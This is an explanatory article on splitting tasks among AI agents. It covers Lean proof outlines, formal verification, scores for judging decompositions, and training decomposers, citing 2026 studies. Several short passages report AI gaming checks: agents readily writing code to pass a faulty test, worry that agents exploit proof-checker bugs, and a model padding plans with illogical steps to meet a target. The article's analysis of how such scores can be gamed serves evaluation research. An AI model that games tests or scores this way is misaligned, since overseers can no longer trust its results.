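Even experts can find this hard. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking the proof intensively for two months when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair the gap, partly with Richard Taylor's help.

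Engineers can sometimes settle whether a split will work if they can write down the whole task in a simple form. *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (2011) represents a task as a set of states and the events that can happen in each. It gives conditions under which agents that each see only some of the events can carry out the task together. For instance, if two events are both possible in some state, either one agent must see both or the task must allow them in either order. Suppose a warehouse may ship an order or cancel it, but not both. If one agent sees only shipments and another sees only cancellations, they can ship and cancel the same order, so one agent needs to see both events.

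### A proof outline that a computer can check

Formally stated theorems come with such a complete description, unlike most jobs people give to language models. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every proof. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean then lets later proofs use that statement but warns that its proof is missing.

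A decomposer can use this to write an outline. The one below concerns the product of three consecutive whole numbers, such as 4 × 5 × 6 = 120, which is always divisible by 6:

```lean
theorem two_divides (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem three_divides (n : Nat) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem six_divides (n : Nat) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_divides n
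  have h3 := three_divides n
  omega
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", and `omega` is a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The decomposer states the theorem and two lemmas (smaller results that help to prove it), and writes a complete proof of the theorem from the lemmas.
2. Lean checks that proof, taking the lemmas for granted. If it passes, the lemmas imply the theorem.
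3. Workers prove the lemmas separately, and Lean checks each proof.
4. When no `sorry` remains, the theorem has a complete proof.

Lean checks sufficiency in step 2, before anyone has worked on a lemma. If the decomposer left out the lemma about 3, Lean would reject the outline, even though the theorem and the remaining lemma are both true. That omission corresponds to the missing currency subtask in the migration. In the earlier formula g · rⁿ, g is the probability that a split is sufficient, so it is 1 for every outline that Lean accepts.

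The separate proofs also can't clash when someone combines them, because the proof of the main theorem relies only on each lemma being true, however a worker proved it. Formal proof has no equivalent of the implicit decisions that worried Cognition, such as two agents drawing in clashing styles.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, give a more substantial example. Their platform lets anyone's AI agents contribute Lean proofs to shared projects. One project formalised Hao Huang's 2019 theorem about the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Of the 2ⁿ corners, choose any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, which is one more than half. The theorem guarantees that at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. Its proof uses eigenvalues, which are numbers that measure how a matrix stretches space, and needs three main lemmas:

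- A certain matrix A, with one row and one column for each corner, has the eigenvalue √n repeated 2ⁿ⁻¹ times and −√n repeated equally often.
- If someone keeps only m of the N rows of a symmetric matrix, along with the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (1 + N − m)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- If a symmetric matrix contains only −1, 0 and 1, with non-zero entries only between neighbours, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

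To combine them, we keep only the rows and columns of A for the chosen corners, which gives a smaller matrix. Since N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, 1 + N − m = 2ⁿ⁻¹. The 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of A is √n, so the smaller matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

The Lean outline also imports a small fourth lemma, which connects the entries of A to the edges of the cube. Chen and colleagues leave it out when they explain the argument in words, but without a link like this, Lean couldn't apply the lemma about neighbours to this matrix.

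Prove2Me freezes every statement after submission, so nobody can alter a lemma that an outline relies on. A worker can prove a lemma without loading the theorem that depends on it, and the platform marks the theorem as proved when all its lemmas are proved.

### Provers that work from outlines

Two systems from 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Hilbert, used outlines of this kind. In both, a general-purpose model proposed intermediate results, or lemmas, and a specialised prover tried to prove them. If the prover failed on a lemma, Hilbert could split it further. Chen and colleagues report that the DeepSeek provers reached 88.9% on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems.

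The 2026 systems differ in when they split a proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which proves properties of software, has a model write the outline first. Its instructions list common patterns, such as proving A = D through A = B, B = C and C = D, or separating the two halves of an "and" statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that attempts the whole proof first and splits it only if that fails. In *MechMath* (2026), the prover writes a full proof and a tool puts `sorry` in place of the parts Lean rejects, so the proof is divided where it failed.

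A lemma's statement has to contain all the context a worker needs to prove it. *DreamProver* (2026) instructs a model to turn each gap marked `sorry` into a separate theorem, add relevant facts from earlier subgoals as assumptions, and leave the conclusion unchanged. If the model gets this wrong, the worker may prove something that doesn't fit back into the gap. *MechMath* warns of the same problem and uses a verifier to test extracted subgoals. Like *Automating Formal Verification*, it then reassembles the full proof. Lean rejects any piece that doesn't fit, so a bad extraction wastes work but can't produce a false theorem.

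Lean makes it easier to assign blame because it can show exactly which step of a proof fails. In *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026), AI agents wrote a complete argument in ordinary mathematical prose, then had to change steps that Lean couldn't check as written when they translated it. But a worker's failure to prove a lemma doesn't show whether the lemma is false, too hard, or just needs another attempt. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) has a separate agent answer one true-or-false question about the failure, and the answer determines whether the worker tries again or the planner revises the outline.

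Anthropic has reported the largest project of this kind, in which dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, of 13 million lines. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The project succeeded after the researchers switched to Prove2Me, where the agents used a shared graph of theorem statements to choose what to prove next. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, so fewer than 3% were unnecessary, although this excludes attempts that never led to a proof.

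The graph closely followed Wiles's published argument, so mathematicians had in effect supplied the top levels of the split, as people did in most of the earlier experiments. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are better evidence that models can find a split themselves, because there was no earlier proof to follow. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean version has 324 files, but that describes the finished proof and doesn't show how the work to produce it was divided.

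Smaller projects now need few agents. Chen and colleagues report that six agents, using about $400 of subscriptions, formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. An earlier project by another group used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for a combinatorics textbook. The costs aren't directly comparable, because the first is a flat subscription price and the second is for metered use. The newer project also had stronger models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the difference came from the platform.

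### What an accepted outline leaves open

Lean accepts an outline that contains a false lemma. Suppose the decomposer in the small example replaced the lemma about 3 with the claim that 12 always divides the product. The theorem would follow, because any number divisible by 12 is divisible by 6. But 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, which is not divisible by 12, so no worker could prove the lemma.

In the project on Huang's theorem, for example, one agent proposed an outline that used a lemma without a necessary boundary condition, and a second agent disproved the lemma. Prove2Me accepts disproofs as well as proofs, and Lean checks both, so the disproof showed the other agents that the fault was in the outline. The first agent then added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

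A lemma may also be no easier than the theorem. The decomposer could restate the theorem as a lemma and get a valid outline that makes no progress. *P vs NP* (2026) is a less obvious case. This Lean project derives the conjecture P ≠ NP from a single unproved premise called R. Lean accepts the derivation, but all of the remaining difficulty lies in proving R.

Counting proved lemmas doesn't measure progress either. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt on the same problem. After about twenty hours, the agents had 457 Lean-checked lemmas, but Maier found no sign in these figures that an answer was any closer.

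Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, and that failure would at least reveal the mistake. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a worker can prove it and everyone may think the job is done.

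A proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical papers in October 2026, and Xena estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary of that conjecture. Chen and colleagues cite an audit which found that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their sources.

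People don't have to check the meaning of every lemma, because a misstated intermediate lemma does no harm if Lean can still derive the theorem from it. In Prove2Me, people therefore check only the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and a short list of milestones. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. For one number-theory statement, the translation showed that the code covered the case n = 0 and didn't require two sets of numbers to be related.

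The definitions can still be long. According to Xena, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. For VP ≠ VNP, Faisal says Anthropic left it to AI readers to compare its Lean statement with its paper.

A formal proof also depends on the checker being correct, which people can test separately. In 2026, researchers found a cluster of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, and some people worried that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of proving theorems. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent do this without being asked, whereas many of Vaid's agents readily wrote code to pass a faulty test. Breitner responded to the bugs by building a formally verified checker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann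 Hypothesis*, checked a proof with 175,187 modules using Breitner's checker, Lean's own kernel and other independent checkers. Sutherland also separately compared the statements of the five main theorems with a reference version.

### Why software is harder to assemble safely

Many programming languages also check automatically whether parts fit together, using types that describe the kind of data each part takes and returns. Lean checks proofs the same way, treating a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. But types in most programming languages express much less. The type of a sorting function typically specifies only that it takes a list and returns a list, so a function that returns the list unchanged would pass.

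Tests catch some of what types miss. Giving that function the list 3, 1, 2 would expose it. But a sorting function that drops repeated items would pass every test whose list has no repeats. A Lean proof can cover all lists at once if somebody first writes a full specification, namely that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the programmer forgets the requirement about the items, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and Lean will accept a proof of that.

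Some software comes with a good specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates working cryptographic code into Lean and uses AI systems to prove that it is correct. Cryptography suits this approach because mathematicians have already defined what the code should compute. The proofs are about the Lean translation, so they may not hold for the original code if the translation tools make an error.

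An engineer could in principle do the same for the customer records, by stating that every customer must owe the same sum in both systems. Lean would then reject an outline whose workers only copy digits. But the engineer would first have to define what an amount in the old database means, and would find the euro problem while writing that definition.

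## Automated scores for decompositions and whether they predict success

Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas is enough to prove a theorem, but no program can confirm that the steps in a plan to move customer records are enough to complete the move. Developers who want to compare such plans automatically therefore rely on scores. A score is useful if plans that score higher also lead to correct results more often. Researchers seldom test this directly, because it requires running whole tasks many times. They more often show that a score agrees with people's ratings, which can also be wrong.

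### Comparing a plan with a reference

The simplest approach treats one decomposition as the right answer. TaskBench, which Microsoft researchers released in 2023, is an early example. It compares a model's plan with a stored graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose arrows show which call needs another's output. Nodes and arrows each get an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's items that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's items that the model produced.

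The five-subtask plan for the customer records can serve as the reference. It has four arrows, because each subtask after the first depends on the one before it. Another planner might keep the field mapping, the table creation and the billing connection, but copy the data by branch, with one subtask for the German branch and one for all the others. Three of its five subtasks match the reference, so the node F1 is 0.6. Only the arrow from mapping to table creation matches, out of five in the new plan and four in the reference, so the arrow F1 is 0.22. The reference plan would score 1 on both measures, even though it produces wrong invoices. The new plan scores lower but is more likely to expose the euro amounts, because one worker handles only German records.

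Matching a reference makes more sense when the aim is to recover what somebody did. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, reconstruct tasks from recordings of a user's screen, mouse and keyboard. To test their method, they cut up and shuffled 2 to 15 recorded sessions at a time, so they knew which actions belonged together. The method's groupings scored 0.974 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together (1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance). In a separate test, the method recovered 74.9% of the recorded steps, compared with 30.3% for the best competing method.

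Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the recovered structures were useful by turning them into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 30.0% higher than with the best baseline, so the method that matched the reference better also gave better results. But a comparison of a few methods can't show whether small differences in the matching score matter. Also, a recording shows only how somebody did a task, which may not be a good way to divide it.

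### Asking a model to judge the parts

A model can also score a decomposition without a reference. *ASTRA* (2026), from the group Beike Language and Intelligence, does this for questions that it generates to train agents. Each question comes with its answer and a set of subquestions, and each subquestion has an answer and a list of the earlier ones it depends on. A model gives four scores between 0 and 1:

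- Dependency (DC) is the share of subquestions whose listed dependencies are all necessary.
- Atomicity (SA) is the share that nobody could divide further.
- Order (SR) is the share that come after everything they depend on, without needless steps in between.
- Completeness (TC) is 1 if the subquestions and their answers are enough to answer the main question, and 0 otherwise.

The overall quality score is the average,

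QS = (DC + SA + SR + TC) / 4.

If the judge notices that the migration plan ignores currencies, the plan scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.75. A rival plan might convert the euros but have other flaws: two of its five subtasks list a dependency they don't need, three could be divided further, and one follows a needless step. It would score 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, an average of 0.70. The rival would rank lower even though only it can produce correct invoices. The average gives completeness the same weight as each of the other scores, but an incomplete plan fails however high those scores are. A developer could avoid this by rejecting every plan with a completeness of 0 and averaging only the other three scores.

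*ASTRA* uses the score to filter its questions, then turns most subquestions into small programs and runs them to confirm that each returns the expected answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the whole method rose from 49.6% to 64.3% on a test of tool use over several turns, but this doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe a framework for running agents on small models, with three different scores:

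- Coverage is the number of aspects of the request that the subtasks cover, divided by the number of aspects in the request.
- Granularity is the average complexity of the subtasks, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Parallelism is the share of subtasks that depend on no other subtask.

They consider a decomposition good if its coverage is above 0.90 and its granularity is between 4 and 7. Plans meant to run partly in parallel should also have a parallelism above 0. Human evaluators assessed 500 complex tasks, with these results:

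| Arrangement | Coverage | Granularity | Subtasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.92 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 84.1% |
| Parallel | 0.94 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Hybrid | 0.95 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 89.7% |
| Hierarchical (a manager and workers) | 0.96 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 91.2% |

The four arrangements rank in the same order by coverage as by success, while granularity shows no such pattern. This is some evidence that coverage predicts success, but it is based on only four averages, which differ by at most 0.04. The framework also picks the arrangement to suit the task, so each row covers different tasks. Comparing high-coverage and low-coverage plans for the same task would be a much better test.

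Srivastava and colleagues also ran the framework without decomposition. Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks fell by 3.3 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 5.5 points for one with 32 billion. Splitting helped in this framework, but the experiment did not test whether splits with better scores helped more.

### How well judges agree with people

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, needed to count the different claims that language models make about a topic. They had a model split three-sentence passages into claims, and compared a judge model with human raters. Two people rated the quality of 100 examples on a five-point scale and counted the missing claims in another 100, and a third person settled disagreements. For quality, the judge's correlation with the human ratings was 0.60, and the two people's correlation with each other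 was 0.74. For missing claims, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.58, respectively.

By this measure, the judge was roughly as good as a second person at spotting omissions and somewhat worse at rating quality. A correlation of 0.60 means the judge's ratings account for 36% of the variation in people's ratings. That may be enough to compare two prompts over thousands of examples, but it is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting a single split.

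Wright and colleagues then used the judge to compare three prompts on 6,000 examples. One prompt scored 4.58 for quality and missed an average of 0.06 claims per passage. The prompt they chose scored 4.69 but missed 0.25, about four times as many. Their choice was reasonable, since they needed clean claims and planned to analyse only a sample of them. A firm moving its customer records should instead favour completeness, because one missing subtask can spoil the whole migration.

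Small parts can also be easier to produce than useful ones. In *ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026), three models divided seven software requirements documents into single statements, which another step would turn into short design documents such as use cases. In all 21 combinations of document and model, a judge model rated fewer statements as usable (70.7% to 97%) than as atomic (76% to 100%).

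In one of their examples, a statement contains a single requirement but can't be understood on its own. A document states that a product uses the Qt graphics library, and continues: "It must run with all the operating systems that Qt supports." The second sentence is split off as a separate statement, and a worker who receives nothing else can't tell what "it" is.

The statements also sometimes left out much of the original. For one document, 85.6% of GPT-4o's statements passed as atomic, but the statements covered only 35.6% of the text, measured by textual similarity. Some of that loss was deliberate, because the system removes vague and repeated material, and textual similarity is a rough measure of coverage. Still, a developer who looked only at the atomicity score would not know that anything was missing.

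Ayon and colleagues chose their judge with unusual care, testing six models on 291 examples that people had labelled and looking mainly for a low rate of false acceptance. They chose Gemma 3, which accepted 80% of the good statements and 33% of the bad ones. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that a statement is good by 0.80/0.33 ≈ 2.4, compared with 9.5 for the verifier in the earlier step-by-step calculation. Mistral accepted 99% of the good design documents and all of the bad ones, so its approval was no evidence that a document was good. Its F1 score was still 0.84, because nearly three-quarters of the documents were good.

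The system returned rejected documents to the writing model with the judge's comments until they passed or the model ran out of attempts. Almost 100% eventually passed. Prometheus, a separate evaluator that took no part in the revisions, approved between 55% and 97%. A judge's approval is weaker evidence once the writing model has had several attempts to satisfy that judge, although Prometheus may also be stricter, which would explain some of the gap.

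Rubrics, which split the question "is this answer good?" into separate criteria, raise a similar problem. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write criteria that were valid, distinguished good answers from bad, and gave consistent results across judges. Asking for these qualities hardly improved the criteria. Selecting criteria by how they performed on six sample answers worked better, but 17.84% of the selected criteria were invalid for the task. Checking validity before performance removed the invalid criteria, but accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose only from 48.1% to 49.9%. If decompositions behave like rubrics, a prompt that asks for atomic and complete subtasks may do little to produce them.

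Qian and colleagues also found that judges did better when they saw where each criterion belonged in the whole rubric. When an answer broke criteria of several kinds, one judge identified exactly which ones 28.2% of the time with this context and 23.9% without it. The improvement appeared in all six comparisons. A verifier that judges a subtask may benefit from knowing what the subtask is for.

### Rebuilding the answer from the parts

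The reconstruction test checks sufficiency more directly. A model receives the steps of a decomposition and their intermediate answers, but not the original question or the final answer, and tries to work out the final answer. Coverage in this test is the share of problems on which it succeeds. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage of 99.1% on problems about dates and times, 99.3% on difficult mathematics and 87.5% on school arithmetic.

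In one of their arithmetic problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The decomposition has five steps: find the daily total (16), subtract the eggs she eats (13), subtract the eggs she bakes with (9), work out how many are left to sell (9), and multiply by $2. A model given these steps and the first four answers, but not the original question, can calculate that she earns $18. If the last step were "multiply by the price", the model couldn't calculate the answer, and the test would show that the decomposition had left out the price. A judge with access to the original question might fill in the $2 and fail to detect the omission.

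The fourth step in this example repeats the third. An and colleagues measured this kind of redundancy by counting pairs of identical intermediate answers, and found rates between 4.2% and 8.3%. The measure is crude because it would count two unrelated quantities as redundant if both happened to be nine, and it would miss repeated work whose results were worded differently.

The coverage figures are probably inflated, because *STaD* keeps a problem only if the model that wrote the decomposition can still solve it at every level of help. This filter removed 551 of the 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The removed problems were harder for at least one model, whose accuracy was 46.4% on the remaining problems and 36.6% on the full set. If the 99.3% counts only the remaining problems, it doesn't show how often decompositions of the harder ones are sufficient.

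Some decompositions also reveal the answer before the last step. In one problem, the task is to work out how many half-hour meetings two people could hold, given the times when each is free. The steps are to find the overlap, list the possible slots, count them, and put the answer into a fixed format. The model in the reconstruction test is given the count, so it only has to format the answer.

A decomposition can pass the test even if a given worker can't use it. In their main experiment, An and colleagues gave models the correct intermediate answers one at a time and recorded how much help each model needed. On 61 time problems with the same sequence of skills, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% without help and the rest with some help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% without help and still failed on 59% when given every intermediate answer. A score based only on the decomposition couldn't predict both results.

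Another comparison tested whether the list of steps helps without the answers to those steps. The researchers took problems that three models had failed alone but solved when given both the steps and their answers, then replaced the answers with blanks. The models solved only between 7.6% and 14.4% of these problems. However, the prompts presented the steps as already finished, so this was not a fair test of asking a model to carry them out.

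### Voting on the split

MAKER chooses an answer when that answer leads by k votes, and it can choose a decomposition the same way. In an extension that Meyerson and colleagues tested on multiplication, models propose ways to split a problem and then vote on them. The formula for voting on a step still applies if p is redefined as the probability that a vote goes to a sufficient split.

A planner can split 47 × 86 into 47 × 80 plus 47 × 6, or into 40 × 86 plus 7 × 86, and either gives 4,042. An easy mistake is 40 × 80 plus 7 × 6, which gives 3,242. If 70% of votes go to a correct split and the first split to lead by three votes wins, the correct split wins 93% of the time.

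Votes are harder to count when a task has several correct splits. If each voter wrote out a split and only exact matches were counted together, the correct votes would be divided between the two correct splits of 47 × 86, and the mistake could win with fewer than half the votes. Voters should therefore choose from a shared list of candidates, or say whether each candidate is correct.

Voting on splits, like voting on single steps, works only if no wrong split is more popular than the correct one. Ordinary code can check a split for multiplication by trying it on numbers whose product is already known, but a split for a migration is much harder to check. If most planners leave out the currency subtask, a plan without it will win the vote, and adding votes will make that result more certain.

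### Judging a plan by its results

A developer can avoid these indirect measures by running the whole task several times under each plan and comparing the success rates. This measures what the other scores are meant to predict, and it covers the workers, the handovers and the final assembly. It requires many runs and a reliable way to recognise a correct final result.

If two plans succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

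n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each plan. Telling an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 runs per plan, or 2,900 subtask runs if each plan has five subtasks. Telling 80% from 50% takes only about 36 runs per plan. The formula assumes independent runs, so repeating a few cases many times is less informative than the count suggests. That is one reason the tax study, with 40 cases and five runs of each, could not settle a gap of six points.

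Small differences in success rate matter more when a plan has to work reliably. A plan with an 80% success rate has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row, compared with 34% for a plan with a 70% success rate.

So many runs would make no sense for a single migration. But a team that does many migrations could rerun a sample of old ones under several plans, find which easily computed score best predicted success, and use that score from then on. None of the studies of general task planning above did this.

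### Fact-checking as a test case

The best evidence so far comes from fact-checking, because researchers can test which way of splitting the same text leads to more correct verdicts. The usual method is to split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, have a verifier judge each claim, and combine the judgements.

FActScore, from 2023, is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Take the sentence "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, discovered radium and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics." It contains four claims, and the last is false because her second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores 3/4. FActScore doesn't measure the quality of the split. DecompScore, from 2024, does this by counting the claims in the split that the original sentence supports, whether or not they are true. Splitting the Curie sentence into all four claims scores 4, and a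 split that left out the discovery of radium would score 3.

In "Decomposition Dilemmas" (2025), Hu, Long and Wang studied whether splitting claims makes fact-checking more accurate. They found that simpler claims are easier to verify, but splitting introduces errors. A claim may lose context needed to understand it, or the splitter may break a sentence into fragments that don't help in searching for evidence.

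A simple calculation shows why the best number of claims is often somewhere in the middle. Suppose a sentence passes only if all its claims pass, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. It notices a false detail 60% of the time in a whole sentence and 90% of the time when the detail stands alone. If each false sentence contains one false claim and the checks are independent, the results are:

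| Claims per sentence | True sentences accepted | False sentences caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 95% | 60% | 78% |
| 4 | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| 16 | 44% | 95% | 70% |

Splitting a sentence into four claims works better than checking it whole because the false detail is easier to see. Splitting it into sixteen works worse than not splitting it at all, because each extra check is another chance to reject a true sentence.

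Actual measurements show a similar pattern. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several splitters in six test settings by balanced accuracy, the average in the last column above. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per input and reached 64.3%. DyDecomp, which learns when to split, produced 1.7 and reached 64.7%. VeriScore, a prompt that extracts only verifiable claims, produced 8.3 and reached 69.6%.

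The number of claims is not the whole explanation, because a trained version of VeriScore produced 6.7 claims and reached only 66.4%. DyDecomp also used different models from the others. Its errors still fit the theory, since on long answers from Microsoft Copilot it accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search is less likely to find evidence against a false detail when the splitter hasn't isolated it.

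### Training on results and on quality

Magomere and colleagues then trained their own splitter, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to satisfy two kinds of score at once. The model first finds the verifiable part of a sentence and rewrites it to make sense alone. It then notes any relations that must survive the split, such as cause or negation, and writes the claims. It learned this procedure by imitating 13,700 examples from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote several splits of each sentence, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

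The training score is the sum of three equally weighted parts. One rewards correct formatting. Another comes from a judge model's checklist, which asks whether each claim is verifiable, relevant, properly qualified, explicit about what it refers to, and free of additions. The third part depends on the verifier's final verdict:

1 − (p̄ − ℓ)².

Here ℓ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and p̄ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the claims. If a true sentence yields two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, p̄ is √0.36 = 0.6 and the score is 0.84. If the sentence were false, the same probabilities would give a score of 0.64.

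The trained splitter produced 8.1 claims per input and had the highest overall balanced accuracy, 71.4%. The improvement came from the four settings whose data resembled its training data. It averaged 79.1% in those settings, compared with 74.6% for the same model before training and 78.2% for the 405-billion-parameter model with the same prompt. On two datasets of complete answers, its F1 fell slightly after training, from 68.6% to 67.2% and from 60.0% to 59.2%.

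The researchers also tested the parts of the training separately. The table gives F1 scores on a dataset that resembles the training data and on FELM, one of the two datasets of complete answers. Every version with reinforcement learning also included the formatting score.

| Training | Claims, similar data | F1, similar data | F1, FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Imitation | 2.28 | 71.6% | 66.4% |
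| Verifier score | 1.49 | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Imitation, then verifier score | 2.03 | 71.7% | 66.1% |
| Imitation, then checklist | 2.28 | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Imitation, then both | 2.36 | 73.2% | 67.2% |

Training on the verifier's results alone made the verdicts more accurate on familiar data and less accurate on FELM. The model also learned to write fewer, larger claims, which worked well with the verifier on the training data. Adding the checklist after imitation lowered accuracy on familiar data and raised it on FELM, so a higher quality score did not consistently mean better verdicts. Using both scores gave the best result on familiar data. Many of these gaps are only one or two points, so they could easily be noise.

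The benefit partly carried over to a verifier not used in training. With that verifier, the trained splitter had a higher F1 than the untrained one in five of six settings. In the sixth, which had more than 30 claims per answer, the verifier tended to reject almost everything.

Magomere and colleagues define a good split by five criteria: claims of a size that suits the verifier, verifiability, support from the original sentence, coverage, and clarity without context. Three of them also rated the splits of 429 sentences, without knowing which method had produced them, on five somewhat different criteria: verifiability, coherence, clarity, completeness and uniqueness. All three agreed on 74% to 93% of the labels, depending on the criterion.

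The trained splitter scored high on all five criteria. The splits from FActScore's prompt were just as complete but scored close to zero for uniqueness, because their claims overlapped so much. The prompt also had the lowest accuracy in the main comparison, which suggests that redundancy can lower accuracy even when a split scores well for completeness. But the raters compared only four methods, and a rating for a whole method doesn't show whether its better-rated splits led to correct verdicts more often.

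### High scores for poor splits

Of these scores, only the verifier's accuracy has clearly improved final results when used to train a decomposer, and only on data like the training data. There is much less evidence that coverage and agreement with a reference predict success, with only four averages for one and a comparison of a few methods for the other. Scores for atomicity and general quality have mostly agreed with human or AI judges, but the checklist experiment is a reason not to assume that such agreement is enough to predict success. The reconstruction test measures sufficiency well when the answer is known, but it doesn't measure whether the workers can do the subtasks.

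A decomposer could do well on most of these scores without dividing the work usefully. For example, it could propose two subtasks, "solve the problem" and "report the solution". This split would pass the reconstruction test because the intermediate answer would contain everything the test needs, and it would have no redundancy.

Two of the scores in *EFFGEN* are even easier to obtain. The decomposer itself writes the complexity numbers used to calculate granularity, and the example value in its instructions is 5.0, which is inside the target range of 4 to 7. Parallelism is always above 0, because any plan without circular dependencies has at least one subtask that depends on no other subtask. The five-step migration plan scores 0.2 for parallelism, although no two of its subtasks can run at the same time.

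Padding a decomposition with trivially true claims inflates scores that count claims. Adding "Warsaw is a city", "radium is an element" and "physics is a science" to the claims about Marie Curie would raise the FActScore from 3/4 to 6/7 without correcting anything. Magomere and colleagues found such claims in real output, including one that a certain date "is a date".

This can happen even when the decomposer isn't trying to cheat. *ASTRA* tells a model roughly how many reasoning steps each question should need, and reports that the model sometimes added illogical steps just to reach that number. It introduces the order score to detect those steps.

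## Training models to decompose tasks

Developers can also train a model to produce better decompositions by using scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then makes the actions in the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely.

A decomposer is hard to train this way because the reward usually comes only after the workers have acted on its plan. Suppose 80% of a decomposer's plans are sufficient, each plan has five subtasks, and the workers get each subtask right 90% of the time. An insufficient plan always fails, and a sufficient one fails 41% of the time because of worker errors. So 62% of the failed runs started from a sufficient plan, and a reward based only on the final result penalises those plans as heavily as insufficient ones. Averaging over enough runs corrects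 this, but each run requires carrying out a whole task.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they worked on it long before language models. In "feudal" reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in the early 1990s, a manager sets subgoals and rewards the workers below it for reaching them, even if the whole task fails. The manager uses its own reward to learn which subgoals are worth setting. Later hierarchical methods kept this division between choosing subgoals and reaching them.

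The decomposer in iterated amplification avoided the problem by imitating how a person split questions. The fact-checking splitter faced an easy version of the problem, because the verifier's verdict followed directly from the claims. An agent that has to search, read and write for an hour does not get a verdict that quickly.

### A reward for the plan itself

One solution is to score the plan before anyone carries it out. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, do this for a system that answers research questions with long, sourced reports. A planner and an answerer share one small model, Qwen3-8B, but each has its own set of added weights, so the researchers can train them separately. The system works as follows:

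1. The planner reads the question and writes a plan as a graph. Search nodes contain queries, aggregate nodes describe summaries to write from several inputs, and a single answer node describes the final report.
2. Ordinary software runs the searches.
3. The planner reads the results, revises the graph and picks up to four pages to fetch in full.
4. The answerer writes the summaries in the order the graph requires, and then the report.

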